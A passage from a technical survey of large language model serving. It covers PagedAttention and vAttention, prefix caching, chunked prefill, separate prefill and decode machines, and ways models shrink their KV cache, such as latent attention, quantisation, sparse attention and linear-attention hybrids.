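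Throughput grows more slowly than the number of requests, because the GPU has to read every request's cache at each step. For OPT-13B, the cache for seven requests of 500 tokens takes 2.9 GB, and the weights bring the total to 28.9 GB. Reading that at 1.555 TB/s takes 18.6 milliseconds, so the GPU can generate at most 377 tokens per second. With 30 requests, it reads 38.3 GB in 24.6 milliseconds and can generate about 1,220 tokens per second. A batch 4.3 times as large therefore gives up to 3.2 times the throughput for the same hardware cost.

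### Tests against Orca and FasterTransformer

Kwon and colleagues compared vLLM with Orca and with FasterTransformer, an NVIDIA engine designed for low latency. They took the lengths of prompts and answers from ShareGPT and Alpaca, sent requests at random times, and raised the rate until the system could no longer keep up. Beyond that point the queue and users' waiting times keep growing, so the useful measure is the highest rate at which latency stays low.

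"Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention" tests three versions of Orca. One always reserved space for the maximum of 2,048 tokens, one reserved up to twice the space the answer needed, and one knew the exact length of every answer in advance. No real system could know this, so the third version shows the most Orca could gain from predicting lengths. The table gives results for ShareGPT.

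| Compared with | Memory reserved for each request | vLLM's request rate at similar latency |
|---|---|---|
| Orca with known lengths | Exact length of the answer | 1.7 to 2.7 times as high |
| Orca with maximum reservation | 2,048 tokens | 2.7 to 8 times as high |
| FasterTransformer | Maximum length | Up to 22 times as high |

The 22-fold gain over FasterTransformer is weak evidence for the benefit of paging, because FasterTransformer also lacked step-by-step batching. The toughest comparison is with the version of Orca that is given each output's length in advance. vLLM outperformed it mainly by not reserving slots before it needed them. With OPT-13B, vLLM processed 2.2 times as many requests at once as that version, and 4.3 times as many as the version that reserves space for the maximum length.

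vLLM's advantage grew when sequences could share cache blocks. On Alpaca, its lead over the version of Orca that was given each output's length in advance grew from 1.3 times with single answers to 2.3 times with beam search over six candidates. In a translation test, vLLM had 1.67 times the throughput of that version of Orca when every prompt began with the same 80 tokens of instructions and examples, and 3.58 times when the prompts shared 341 tokens.

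Orca's code was not public, so Kwon and colleagues wrote three versions of their own. They assumed that Orca used a buddy allocator, which hands out memory in sizes that are powers of two. In a chatbot test where most prompts had 1,024 tokens, this made all three versions reserve space for a 1,024-token answer, even the one given the answer's true length in advance. vLLM sustained twice the request rate of these versions. Some of that lead depends on a guess about Orca's allocator, and the original Orca may have done better or worse.

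The gains also shrink when memory is plentiful. OPT-175B ran on eight GPUs with 264 GB for the cache, and Alpaca's texts are short, so two of the Orca versions could form batches large enough to make the work compute-bound. vLLM's advantage over them was smaller as a result. Kwon and colleagues also do not expect paging to help most other GPU workloads. In training, for example, array sizes are known in advance, so the software can plan where to store them.

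With paging, vLLM's attention kernel took 20 to 26% longer than FasterTransformer's because it had to look up the block table, handle more special cases and process texts of different lengths. This slowdown affected only attention, and the larger batches more than made up for it. Very small blocks give the GPU too little to process in parallel, while large ones waste slots. On ShareGPT, block sizes from 16 to 128 tokens worked best, but on Alpaca anything above 32 was clearly worse because many texts were shorter than a block. vLLM therefore uses blocks of 16 tokens by default.

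### vAttention: leaving the paging to the GPU

Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *vAttention*, agree that memory should be allocated on demand but object to doing it in the serving engine. GPUs already have virtual memory, with hardware that translates addresses. PagedAttention adds a second translation, which every attention kernel has to support.

Critics of paging mainly complain that it makes new kernels harder to adopt. Adding paging to FlashAttention-2 took about 280 lines of code at first, and connecting vLLM to the decode kernels of FlashInfer, another attention library, took more than 600 lines in over 15 files. FlashAttention-3 came out without support for paging, so engines that relied on paging could not use the fastest H100 kernel right away. Meanwhile, vLLM's own decode kernel had fallen behind, taking up to 2.8 times as long as FlashAttention-2's.

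They also measured how much paging slowed kernels that did support it. On an A100, the paged prefill kernels of FlashAttention-2 and FlashInfer were up to 37% and 42% slower than the same libraries' non-paged kernels, and paged kernels executed 7 to 13% more instructions. Paging also required the CPU to prepare block tables, which at one point accounted for 30% of the latency of vLLM's decode steps and still accounted for up to 10% after a fix.

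vAttention gives each request an unbroken range of virtual addresses long enough for the maximum context. This costs almost nothing, since addresses take up no physical memory until the software maps some to them. Yi-34B, a model with 60 layers and a maximum context of 200,000 tokens, needs about 200 MB of addresses per request for the keys of one layer on each of two GPUs. For 500 requests, with keys and values in every layer, this comes to 12 TB per GPU, well within the 128 TB available to a program. The engine maps physical memory to a range as its request grows. The kernel sees one continuous array and needs no changes.

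NVIDIA's functions for mapping GPU memory were not designed for KV caches, and one problem is that they are slow. Mapping a page takes about 40 microseconds, and Yi-34B needs 120 new pages to extend one request, which adds about 5 milliseconds to a step. But decoding adds exactly one token to each request per step, so vAttention can work out one step ahead which requests will need memory and map it in the background. It also reuses the memory of finished requests for new ones without unmapping it.

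The other problem is that NVIDIA's functions allocate at least 2 MB at a time. For Llama 3 8B on one GPU, a page of that size holds the keys of 1,024 tokens in one layer, which brings back much of the internal fragmentation that paging had removed. Prabhu and colleagues modified the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver to allow pages of 64 KB, which hold 32 tokens. In a test with chat requests on two GPUs, the smaller pages raised the same model's largest batch size from 203 to 258. They also describe a way to avoid modifying the driver by storing cache data from all the layers in the same 2 MB page, but some kernels could not read that layout.

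vAttention sped up prefill but made little difference to decode. For prompts of 192,000 tokens, prefill was 1.24 to 1.26 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2's paged kernel. In decode, for Yi-6B with 16 requests, attention took 11.3 milliseconds per step with vAttention and 11.5 with the paged kernel. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that a decode kernel can do the extra work of paging while it waits for data from HBM, whereas prefill is compute-bound and has no such idle time.

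*vTensor* (2024), which proposes a similar use of virtual memory, reports nearly the opposite. In its tests, paging slowed FlashAttention by 43% on average in decode and by 15% in a form of prefill, and by much more for some input sizes. The slowdown therefore seems to depend a good deal on the kernel and test, and neither set of figures is a reliable estimate of how much paging slows attention in general.

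In complete runs, vAttention had 1.13 to 1.18 times the throughput of paged FlashAttention-2 and 1.14 to 1.23 times that of paged FlashInfer. The task was to summarise scientific papers, in requests of 64,000 to 192,000 tokens, with an average of 356 prompt tokens per answer token. This workload is close to the best case for a method that speeds up only prefill. A chatbot with short prompts and long answers would gain much less.

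### What serving engines did next

Engines kept their block tables, and kernel developers added support for them. kadeng (2024) added this support to FlashAttention-3 in *Paged Attention support for FA3*, which the project merged in November 2024. vLLM has since replaced its original kernel and now marks *Paged Attention*, the document that explains that kernel, as historical.

vLLM now treats attention kernels as interchangeable parts behind a common interface. By default, vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* lists FlashAttention as the first choice on the A100 and H100 generations and FlashInfer on large Blackwell GPUs, with FlashAttention second. Versions 2, 3 and 4 of FlashAttention all accept blocks of any multiple of 16 tokens there. When Prabhu and colleagues ran their tests, FlashAttention-2 needed blocks of at least 256. FlashAttention, which at first processed only prompts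 for vLLM, can now read the paged cache in decode as well.

Adapting kernels to paging has also become less work, because FlexAttention, PyTorch's generator of attention kernels, can add paging support automatically. It converts the list of blocks a kernel should process into their locations in memory, so a researcher can describe a new form of attention without mentioning the block table (*Flex Attention*, 2024).

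*Triton Attention Backend Deep Dive* (vLLM, 2026) describes a paged kernel that teams at IBM, Red Hat and AMD wrote for vLLM in Triton. The kernel has about 800 lines of code, compared with around 70,000 for FlashAttention-3, and runs unchanged on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs. It matched FlashAttention-3's speed when generating long answers with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. That test ran one request at a time with a 500-token prompt, so it did not cover the long prefills where Prabhu and colleagues measured a slowdown.

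Some of the original difficulty remains on other hardware, such as Google's TPUs, which rely on a compiler that works best when the shape of the data is known in advance. Paging requires the chip to gather blocks from addresses available only at run time, and to write new tokens one at a time into partly filled blocks. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) presents a TPU kernel designed to handle this.

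Block tables are now the usual way to manage a KV cache. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) notes that later cache systems kept them. vAttention's dependence on a modified driver probably limited its adoption. It also required particular versions of PyTorch and CUDA, so Sivashanmugam could not run it on a current setup (*Elastic KV Cache for LLM Serving*, 2026).

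GPU virtual memory has other uses, however. vLLM uses it to release a model's memory while the model is idle and restore it later. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) proposes using it to let several models on one GPU share memory for their caches.

vLLM sets memory aside for the temporary results of the largest prefill step, and this memory is idle during decode. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a 40 GB A100, with up to 32,768 prompt tokens per step, it came to about 3 GB, or 16% of the size of the KV cache. Sivashanmugam's software added this memory to the pool of cache blocks during decode and took it back before each prefill, which raised the cache's capacity from 314,000 tokens to 364,000. But limiting prefill to 8,192 tokens per step raised the capacity to 375,000 tokens without new software, and users waited only about 1% longer for the first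 token.

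## Scheduling and sharing work across requests and machines

PagedAttention makes room for more requests, and Orca's step-by-step batching lets them join and leave the batch after every token. The engine still has to choose what to process in each step. It also wastes time if it recomputes keys and values for text it has just processed.

Users notice two delays. The time to first token covers queueing and prefill, and the time between tokens is roughly the length of a decode step. Larger batches raise throughput but lengthen each step. In the earlier estimate for OPT-13B, increasing the batch from 7 requests to 30 more than triples throughput, but each user waits about a third longer for each token. Operators therefore set limits on both delays and measure goodput, the number of requests per second a system can serve within those limits.

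### Prefix caching

Each token's entry in the KV cache depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 6,000 tokens have the same first 6,000 entries. The engine can keep these entries after one request and reuse them in the next.

The engine can find such matches by computing a hash for each block, a short number derived from the block's tokens and all the tokens before it. Two hashes match only if the prompts are identical up to that point. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mooncake*, give an example from Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two requests of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens arrived three seconds apart, and their first 12 blocks of 512 tokens had the same hashes. The engine could reuse those 6,144 tokens and process only the last 328 of the second prompt.

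*SGLang* (2023) introduced a serving engine of the same name that instead uses a tree, in which each branch holds a sequence of tokens with their keys and values. The engine matches each new request against the tree from the root and starts a new branch where the tokens differ. When memory runs short, it deletes the least recently used branch that has no others growing from it, so a shared opening stays in memory longer than the conversations that use it. Cached text and running requests share the same memory, and under heavy load the engine discards the cache to keep the batch large.

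The order of requests also affects how much cached work can be reused. If the cache has room for only one of two long sets of instructions, A and B, serving requests in the order A, B, A, B means processing instructions four times, while A, A, B, B means processing them twice. SGLang therefore serves the requests with the longest match in the cache first. For a fixed set of requests, this order provably gives the highest possible share of reused tokens, provided the cache can hold the longest request. In SGLang's benchmarks, it came within 4% of the optimum on average. However, a request that matches nothing may wait a very long time.

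Agents benefit most, because they resend a growing conversation at every step. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. At each step the model writes 200 tokens and a tool returns 800, so the next prompt is 1,000 tokens longer. Over 50 steps, the engine has to prefill

without caching: 50 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,725,000 tokens

with caching: 10,000 + 49 × 800 = 49,200 tokens

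The 200 tokens that the model wrote are already in the cache from decode. Without caching, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps:

| Steps | Tokens prefilled without caching | With caching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145,000 | 17,200 | 8 |
| 50 | 1,725,000 | 49,200 | 35 |
| 100 | 5,950,000 | 89,200 | 67 |

Savings on this scale are why many providers charge less for cached input. But caching does not shorten decode, because the model still reads the whole KV cache to generate each new token.

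SGLang reached up to 6.4 times the throughput of other systems, including a version of vLLM that did not yet reuse prompts in this way. Some of that gain came from running parts of a program in parallel and generating structured output faster. There was almost no gain in chats with long answers. A month of real use on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, is better evidence for caching itself. SGLang reused 52% of prompt tokens for one model and 74% for another, and the second model's first token arrived 1.7 times as fast. In a test with nothing to reuse, managing the tree used to find matches took only 0.2 of 74.3 seconds.

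How much cached work a service can reuse depends on its traffic. Qin and colleagues found that even an unlimited cache could supply only 55% of the blocks needed for an hour of Kimi's requests, which averaged 8,590 input tokens and 182 output tokens. For a service that answers questions about scientific papers, the figure was as high as 90%.

Changing a single token near the start of a prompt, such as part of the current time, makes the stored keys and values for everything after it unusable. *Context Language Models* (2026) extends SGLang to reuse them for text that remains after such a change, for example when a chat service removes the model's earlier reasoning from a conversation. The result is no longer exact, because the stored keys and values still reflect the removed text. This kind of reuse can reduce accuracy, and SGLang's developers cite losses of up to 43% for an earlier method,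 Prompt Cache.

A shared cache can also leak information, because an answer starts sooner when the opening of its prompt is already cached. A customer who sends a guess and times the response may learn that someone else recently sent the same text. Providers respond by letting a request match only cached text from the same customer, which prevents reuse between unrelated customers.

### Chunked prefill

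A long prompt can delay every other request in the batch. Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights, takes about 1,150 milliseconds to process a 4,000-token prompt on eight A100s, but only about 200 milliseconds for a decode step with 32 requests. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports pauses of several seconds in the then-current version of vLLM, which processed new prompts as soon as there was memory for them. FasterTransformer avoided the pauses by finishing the whole batch before processing new prompts, but this greatly reduced throughput.

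These pauses also limited what PagedAttention could achieve. Under tight limits on the time between tokens, vLLM served about the same load whether Agrawal and colleagues allowed 32, 64 or 128 requests in a batch. The larger batches fit in memory, but each new prompt still interrupted all the answers in progress.

Sarathi-Serve splits prompts into chunks, a method from the same group's earlier paper, *SARATHI* (2023). The engine fills each step's token budget first with one token for every request in decode, then with part of a prompt. With a budget of 512 tokens and 32 requests in decode, each step has room for 480 prompt tokens, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes nine steps, during which all 32 answers continue. The extra tokens add little time because decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, and a chunk of about 512 tokens is enough to keep them busy.

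The budget sets the balance between the two delays. A small budget keeps steps short but makes prefill less efficient, partly because each chunk must read the keys and values of all the chunks before it. For Yi-34B, chunks of 512 tokens lengthened prefill by up to 25%, while chunks of 2,048 added almost no time. In some cases a chunk of 257 tokens took 32% longer than one of 256, because GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size.

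In a test with scientific papers, processing whole prompts alongside decode gave a median time to first token of 3.78 seconds and a 99th-percentile gap between tokens of 1.38 seconds. Splitting the prompts into chunks raised the median time to first token to 3.90 seconds but cut the 99th-percentile gap to 0.17 seconds. Within strict latency limits, Sarathi-Serve handled up to 2.6 times vLLM's load for Mistral-7B on one A100 and up to 3.7 times for Yi-34B on two. The gain for Falcon-180B was up to 5.6 times. In that test, the model's layers were split between two machines, and evenly sized chunks kept one machine from waiting for the other.

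### Attention kernels for decode

FlashAttention-2 keeps a GPU busy by giving different queries to different processors. Jia points out in lecture slides that this fails during decoding, when each request has only one new query. One request to a model with 16 heads would occupy only 16 of the A100's 108 processors.

*Flash-Decoding for long-context inference* (Dao, Haziza and colleagues, 2023) divides the keys and values instead. With six pieces per head, the same request occupies 96 processors. Each computes attention over its own piece, and a final step merges the results with the online softmax rule. In the earlier example with four keys, one processor would get 18.81 from the first two and another would get 39.53 from the last two. Weighting these results by their sums of exponentials, 0.154 and 1.050 on a common scale, gives an average of 36.88, as before. Dao and colleagues report up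 to eight times faster generation for very long texts. The gain is smaller when a large batch already keeps every processor busy.

Real batches mix short and long requests, so a processor handling a long cache can keep the others waiting. The kernel library in *FlashInfer* (2025) has a scheduler that spreads the work evenly. The library also describes different cache layouts in one common format and compiles a kernel for each form of attention on demand. *Faster Than Flash* (2026) reduces how much of the cache is read. Its kernel scans a heavily compressed copy and loads in full only the parts that seem relevant, so the output is approximate.

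### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefix caching, chunked prefill and decode kernels all help on a single GPU. An operator with several GPUs can also run prefill and decode on separate ones, so that neither delays the other.

*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit of running prefill and decode on separate GPUs, using a 13-billion-parameter model with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. One A100 doing both jobs could serve 1.6 requests per second within the latency limits. A GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two GPUs for prefill and one for decode can therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU doing both.

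The system has to send each request's KV cache from the prefill GPU to the decode GPU. For OPT-66B, a 512-token prompt produces a 1.13 GB cache, so ten requests per second need a connection of about 90 gigabits per second. The machines in the DistServe tests were connected at only 25 gigabits per second. DistServe therefore put the same layers of the prefill and decode copies in one machine, where the GPUs have much faster links. Transfers then took less than 0.1% of the total time, even for OPT-175B.

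DistServe's headline result of 7.4 times as many requests comes from a chatbot test against DeepSpeed-MII, an engine with chunked prefill. Against the same engine, it handled 1.6 times as many requests for code completion and 1.8 times as many for summarization. Against vLLM, which mixed prefill and decoding without chunking, it handled 2.0 to 5.7 times as many. Chunking therefore provides part of the benefit of separating the two phases, without extra machines.

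Zhong and colleagues recommend simpler designs for people with one or a few GPUs, since each phase needs its own copy of the weights and there is little room to adjust how the GPUs are divided between phases. They also expect chunked prefill to suit offline work better, because nobody is waiting for individual tokens and keeping batches full matters more.

The two phases can also use different hardware. According to *Splitwise* (2023), generating tokens does not need the newest GPUs because it uses little of their computing power. Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured an average overhead of less than about 0.8% for moving the caches between machines. Microsoft's *Splitwise improves GPU usage by splitting LLM inference phases* describes clusters with one pool of machines for prompts, one for tokens and a third that switches between the two as demand changes. Compared with an ordinary H100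 cluster, one design had 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, and another had 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power.

The number of machines assigned to prefill and to decode has to suit the traffic. In Qin and colleagues' 2024 tests, three machines for prefill and one for decode served 20% more requests than four vLLM machines on one dataset and 40% more on another. With two machines for each phase, the first token took longer to arrive than with vLLM.

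Overload can also waste prefill work. If the decode machines are full when a prompt finishes prefill, the system has to reject the request. Moonshot's engineers tried checking the load on the decode machines before starting prefill, but the measurement was out of date by the time prefill ended. The system accepted too many requests, then too few, and the prefill and decode machines took turns being busy while the other group was idle. Predicting the load a short time ahead reduced these swings. In a replay of 23,000 requests at double speed, rejections fell from 4,183 to 3,771 with the early check and to 3,589 with prediction.

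### Keeping caches outside the GPU

A useful prefix cache soon outgrows HBM. To reach the 55% limit in Kimi's traffic, the cache needed room for about 50,000 blocks, or 25.6 million tokens. For a model with the shape of Llama 2 70B, that many tokens take up 8.4 TB, while a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of HBM. Engines therefore move older blocks to the CPU's memory, to solid-state drives or to other machines.

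This pays off only if loading a cache is faster than computing it again. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in a later *Mooncake* paper, derive the condition

B / G > 2ds / (g (4pd + 22d²))

where B is the loading speed in bytes per second, G the arithmetic rate, p the number of reused tokens, d the hidden size, s the bytes per number and g the number of query heads that share each key and value. Larger models meet it more easily, because the arithmetic per token grows roughly with d² and the cache only with d.

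For Llama 3 70B, the key-value cache for a shared prefix of 8,192 tokens takes 2.7 GB. Eight A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, would need at least 0.46 seconds to recompute it, so loading the cache is faster than recomputing it above about 6 GB/s. A 100-gigabit network card can deliver it in 0.21 seconds. Eight H800s compute faster, which raises the threshold to 19 GB/s, more than that card can supply.

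Mooncake pools the CPU memory and drives of all the machines, and copies frequently used cache blocks to several machines to avoid congestion. A single machine's memory could provide at most half of the possible reuse. With pooling, the share of tokens reused was up to 2.36 times as high as with separate caches, and prefill time fell by up to 48%.

The full Mooncake system was tested on 16 machines with eight A800 GPUs each, under three limits on the time between tokens. It served 59% more requests than versions of vLLM with prefix caching or chunked prefill under the loosest limit, and 498% more under the strictest. In daily use, Mooncake let Kimi handle 115% more requests on A800s and 107% more on H800s than Moonshot's previous systems did. By early 2025, Mooncake ran on thousands of machines and processed over 100 billion tokens a day. Slides from a 2026 meeting of the IETF, an internet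 standards body, still present it as Kimi's serving platform.

Most such systems keep everything until the pool is full, then delete whatever was used least recently. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) argues that this approach ignores how resource demands differ once prefill and decode run on separate machines, and trains a policy to choose what to keep.

### Sending requests to the right machine

If each machine has its own cache, a request sent to the wrong one has to be processed from the beginning. vLLM's *Introducing Kinference* (2026), a post by the tool's developers at Buoyant, describes a router that estimates which machine would need to do the least work for each request. In one of their tests, it cut the median time to first token by 95% compared with the standard load balancing in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers. Goodput was 7.4 times as high for requests with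 a shared opening and about 3.5 times as high for conversations. The standard method ignores caches, so these figures show the benefit of taking them into account more than the advantage over other cache-aware routers.

By late 2026 these techniques were standard in serving software, from single computers to large clusters. vLLM's version for Apple computers includes prefix caching. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, which coordinates many GPUs, extends cache-aware routing and the separation of prefill and decode to images and video. Separating these two phases and pooling caches requires fast networks and steady traffic, which mainly operators of large clusters have.

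New model designs complicate prefix caching. Most layers of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a key and a value for every token. An engine can reuse the first 6,000 tokens of an ordinary cache by ignoring the rest, but it cannot recover an earlier state from a summary that later tokens have changed. The engine therefore has to save copies of the summary along the way and decide how often to save them. vLLM (2026) reports that Moonshot contributed its own implementation of prefix caching for the model.

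## Changing the model so that there is less to store and read

FlashAttention and PagedAttention do not change the model's mathematics. Designers can also change the model itself, so that each token takes up fewer bytes in the KV cache or each new token requires reading less of it. The changed model gives different answers, so its designers also have to show that it is no worse.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has taken this furthest. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists three ways to shrink the cache: make each entry smaller, store one entry for several tokens, or let several layers use the same entries. When these methods are combined, their savings multiply. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, while DeepSeek's first model stored 437 times as many.

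### Sharing keys and values between heads

In the original transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention gives each head its own queries but lets a group of heads share one key and one value per token, so that

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short vector c per token in each layer. Every head has a learned matrix U that turns c into that head's key. The software doesn't need to rebuild the keys, because

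q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

The model multiplies the query by Uᵀ once and compares the result with the stored vectors directly. For the values, it averages the stored vectors first and then applies the head's value matrix to the average. This rearrangement does not work for information about a token's position, so the cache also stores that information in a short extra key shared by all heads.

The table compares the three designs for a model with the same shape as DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and 128 heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head. The comparison assumes that each number takes 16 bits.

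| Design | Numbers per token in each layer | Bytes per token | A request of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: 128 keys and 128 values | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 4.0 TB |
| Grouped: 8 keys and 8 values | 2,048 | 250 KB | 250 GB |
| Latent: 512 numbers, plus 64 for position | 576 | 70 KB | 70 GB |

Sharing also lets the GPU do more arithmetic on each byte it reads. During decode, plain attention does about one operation per byte, and attention with 16 query heads to a group does 16. In the latent design, all 128 heads use the same 1,152-byte entry, so it does about 240 operations per byte, more than the 156 an A100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Part of that increase is extra work, since each head handles vectors of 512 to 576 numbers instead of 128 and does about four times the arithmetic. The kernel also has to load each entry once for all the heads that share it. If it loaded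 the entry separately for every head, the smaller cache would still save memory but much less time.

Heads that share keys have fewer ways to tell tokens apart. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) gives grouped-query attention 9 out of 10 for expressiveness and the plain design 10, but these are one reviewer's own ratings. Adoption of grouped-query attention is better evidence that the loss is small. DeepSeek describes eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each as a common configuration.

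### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Quantisation stores the same keys and values in fewer bits. Unlike low-precision attention, it does not require the GPU to multiply in the smaller format, because the kernel can convert the keys and values back to 16 bits on the chip before using them. Decode still gets faster if the conversion is quick, because most of the time spent on attention goes to reading the cache.

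TurboQuant, which researchers at Google and New York University published in 2025, works on models that are already trained. It multiplies each vector by a random rotation, much as FlashAttention-3 does before rounding to 8 bits. After the rotation, every coordinate follows nearly the same bell curve whatever the original vector was, so the software can choose the best values to round to in advance, without sample data. With 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits per number, the mean squared error for a vector of length 1 is about 0.36, 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009. At 4 bits, the typical error is about 9% of the vector's length.

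Rounding that minimises this error also shrinks the vectors, so dot products come out too small on average, by about a third at 1 bit and an eighth at 2. A second version of TurboQuant uses one bit per number to correct this bias. The TurboQuant paper reports no loss of quality at 3.5 bits and a slight loss at 2.5. With a cache less than a quarter of the usual size, Llama 3.1 8B was as good at finding a single sentence in texts of up to 104,000 tokens as it was with the full cache. That test is easy because the model has to find only one thing. Google also reported an eightfold speedup in computing scores on an H100, but it compared against 32-bit keys, which are twice the size that serving engines normally store.

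DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the 4-bit cache during the last stage of training, so the weights could adapt to the rounding. Each cache entry of 512 numbers takes 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes for scale factors. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality, but it kept the entries for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

### Reading only part of the cache

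Even with smaller entries, the model still reads the entry of every earlier token for each new token. Sparse attention skips most of these entries. Block-sparse FlashAttention used a pattern fixed in advance, while DeepSeek trains its models to select which entries to read based on the text.

DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention in February 2025. Each query reads a short summary of every block of earlier tokens, then reads the few highest-scoring blocks in full, along with the most recent tokens. The method selects whole blocks because GPUs read neighbouring memory addresses faster than scattered ones.

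Its successor, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, selects individual tokens. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, a small component called the indexer first scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's few heads. Their queries qⱼ and weights wⱼ come from token t, the key kₛ comes from token s, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128K context. The entries it needs are scattered, so DeepSeek used the form of latent attention in which all the heads read the same stored vector, and each entry serves every head.

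DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to imitate the model's full attention weights. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on 944 billion tokens. The new model did about as well as V3.1-Terminus on standard benchmarks and in users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and four points better on an outside test of reasoning over long documents. The comparison is fairly clean because both models went through the same kind of post-training, although the sparse one had seen more data.

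Sparse attention does not shrink the cache, since a later token may need any entry. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that each layer repeats these comparisons, which become a significant part of attention's computation in long contexts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that also merge tokens. About half the layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, a weighted average with learned weights, and an indexer picks 1,024 of these entries to read in the larger model, V4-Pro. The other layers store one entry for every 128 tokens and read them all. Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens unmerged. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10% of its cache. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size a grouped design with eight key-value heads would need, or 5 GB instead of 250 GB.

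In V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, only four of the 40 layers store entries for the whole text. Two layers look only at recent tokens, and the remaining 34 reuse what the four have stored. An entry takes 288 bytes, and the indexer's key, in 4-bit numbers with their scale factors, adds 68. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token:

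3 × 356 / 2 + 356 = 890 bytes per token

A million tokens thus take 0.9 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the recent tokens. Each new token requires only a quarter more arithmetic with a million tokens of context than with 4,000.

DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, before post-training, give some idea of their quality. LongBench-V2 tests understanding of long documents, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests programming.

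| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billion) | 671 | 284 | 1,600 | 552 |
| Cache at a million tokens, relative to V3.2 | 100% | 7% | 10% | about 2% |
| LongBench-V2 | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

Scores on long documents rose while the cache shrank by more than 90%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of compression. The last column hints that compression may hurt performance on long documents, where V4.1-Flash is six points behind V4-Pro despite beating it on knowledge and programming. On those documents, V4.1-Flash barely beats V4-Flash, a model half its size. After post-training, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on a test of retrieval from a million tokens, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's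 Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro's accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and fell beyond that. DeepSeek warns that V4.1-Flash may select the wrong entries in untested situations.

### Layers with a memory of fixed size

Linear attention stores no entries for individual tokens at all. It replaces the exponential e^(q·k) in softmax with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function of one vector. The factor φ(q) is then the same in every term of the sum and can move outside it:

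o = φ(q) S / (φ(q) · z), where S = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ vᵢ and z = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)

S and z do not depend on the query, so the model can add each new token's contribution to them and discard that token's key and value. The work for N tokens is then proportional to Nd² instead of N²d, as Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Speed Always Wins*.

The drawback is that all the tokens share one matrix. In the basic form nothing leaves S, so old and new contributions become hard to tell apart. Newer versions let old contents fade, or remove what S already holds for a key before storing a new value for it. Gated DeltaNet, used in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, and Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention do both. But a 128 × 128 matrix can still keep only about 128 associations apart, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), because at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be at right angles to one another. Sun and colleagues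 report that linear attention is especially weak at recalling details from long texts.

Most models that use linear attention are therefore hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers so that they can still look up any earlier token. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers are linear. *HYPIC* (2026) calculates that each of these holds 1 MiB per request, while a full-attention layer holds 256 MiB at 128K tokens. The whole model then needs

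10 × 256 + 30 × 1 = 2,590 MiB

compared with 10,240 MiB if all 40 layers used full attention. With a quarter of the layers unchanged, the saving can never exceed a factor of four, however long the text is.

Other hybrids use different kinds of layers to store and read less. NVIDIA's Nemotron models include Mamba layers, which are also recurrent and have a fixed-size state. OpenAI's gpt-oss has layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, which *HySparse* (2026) says can be as short as 128 tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, 18 of 36 layers still use full attention. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) says hybrids have competitive accuracy, but their remaining full-attention layers take up most of the decoding time in long contexts. Developers also have to choose the mix of layers before training.

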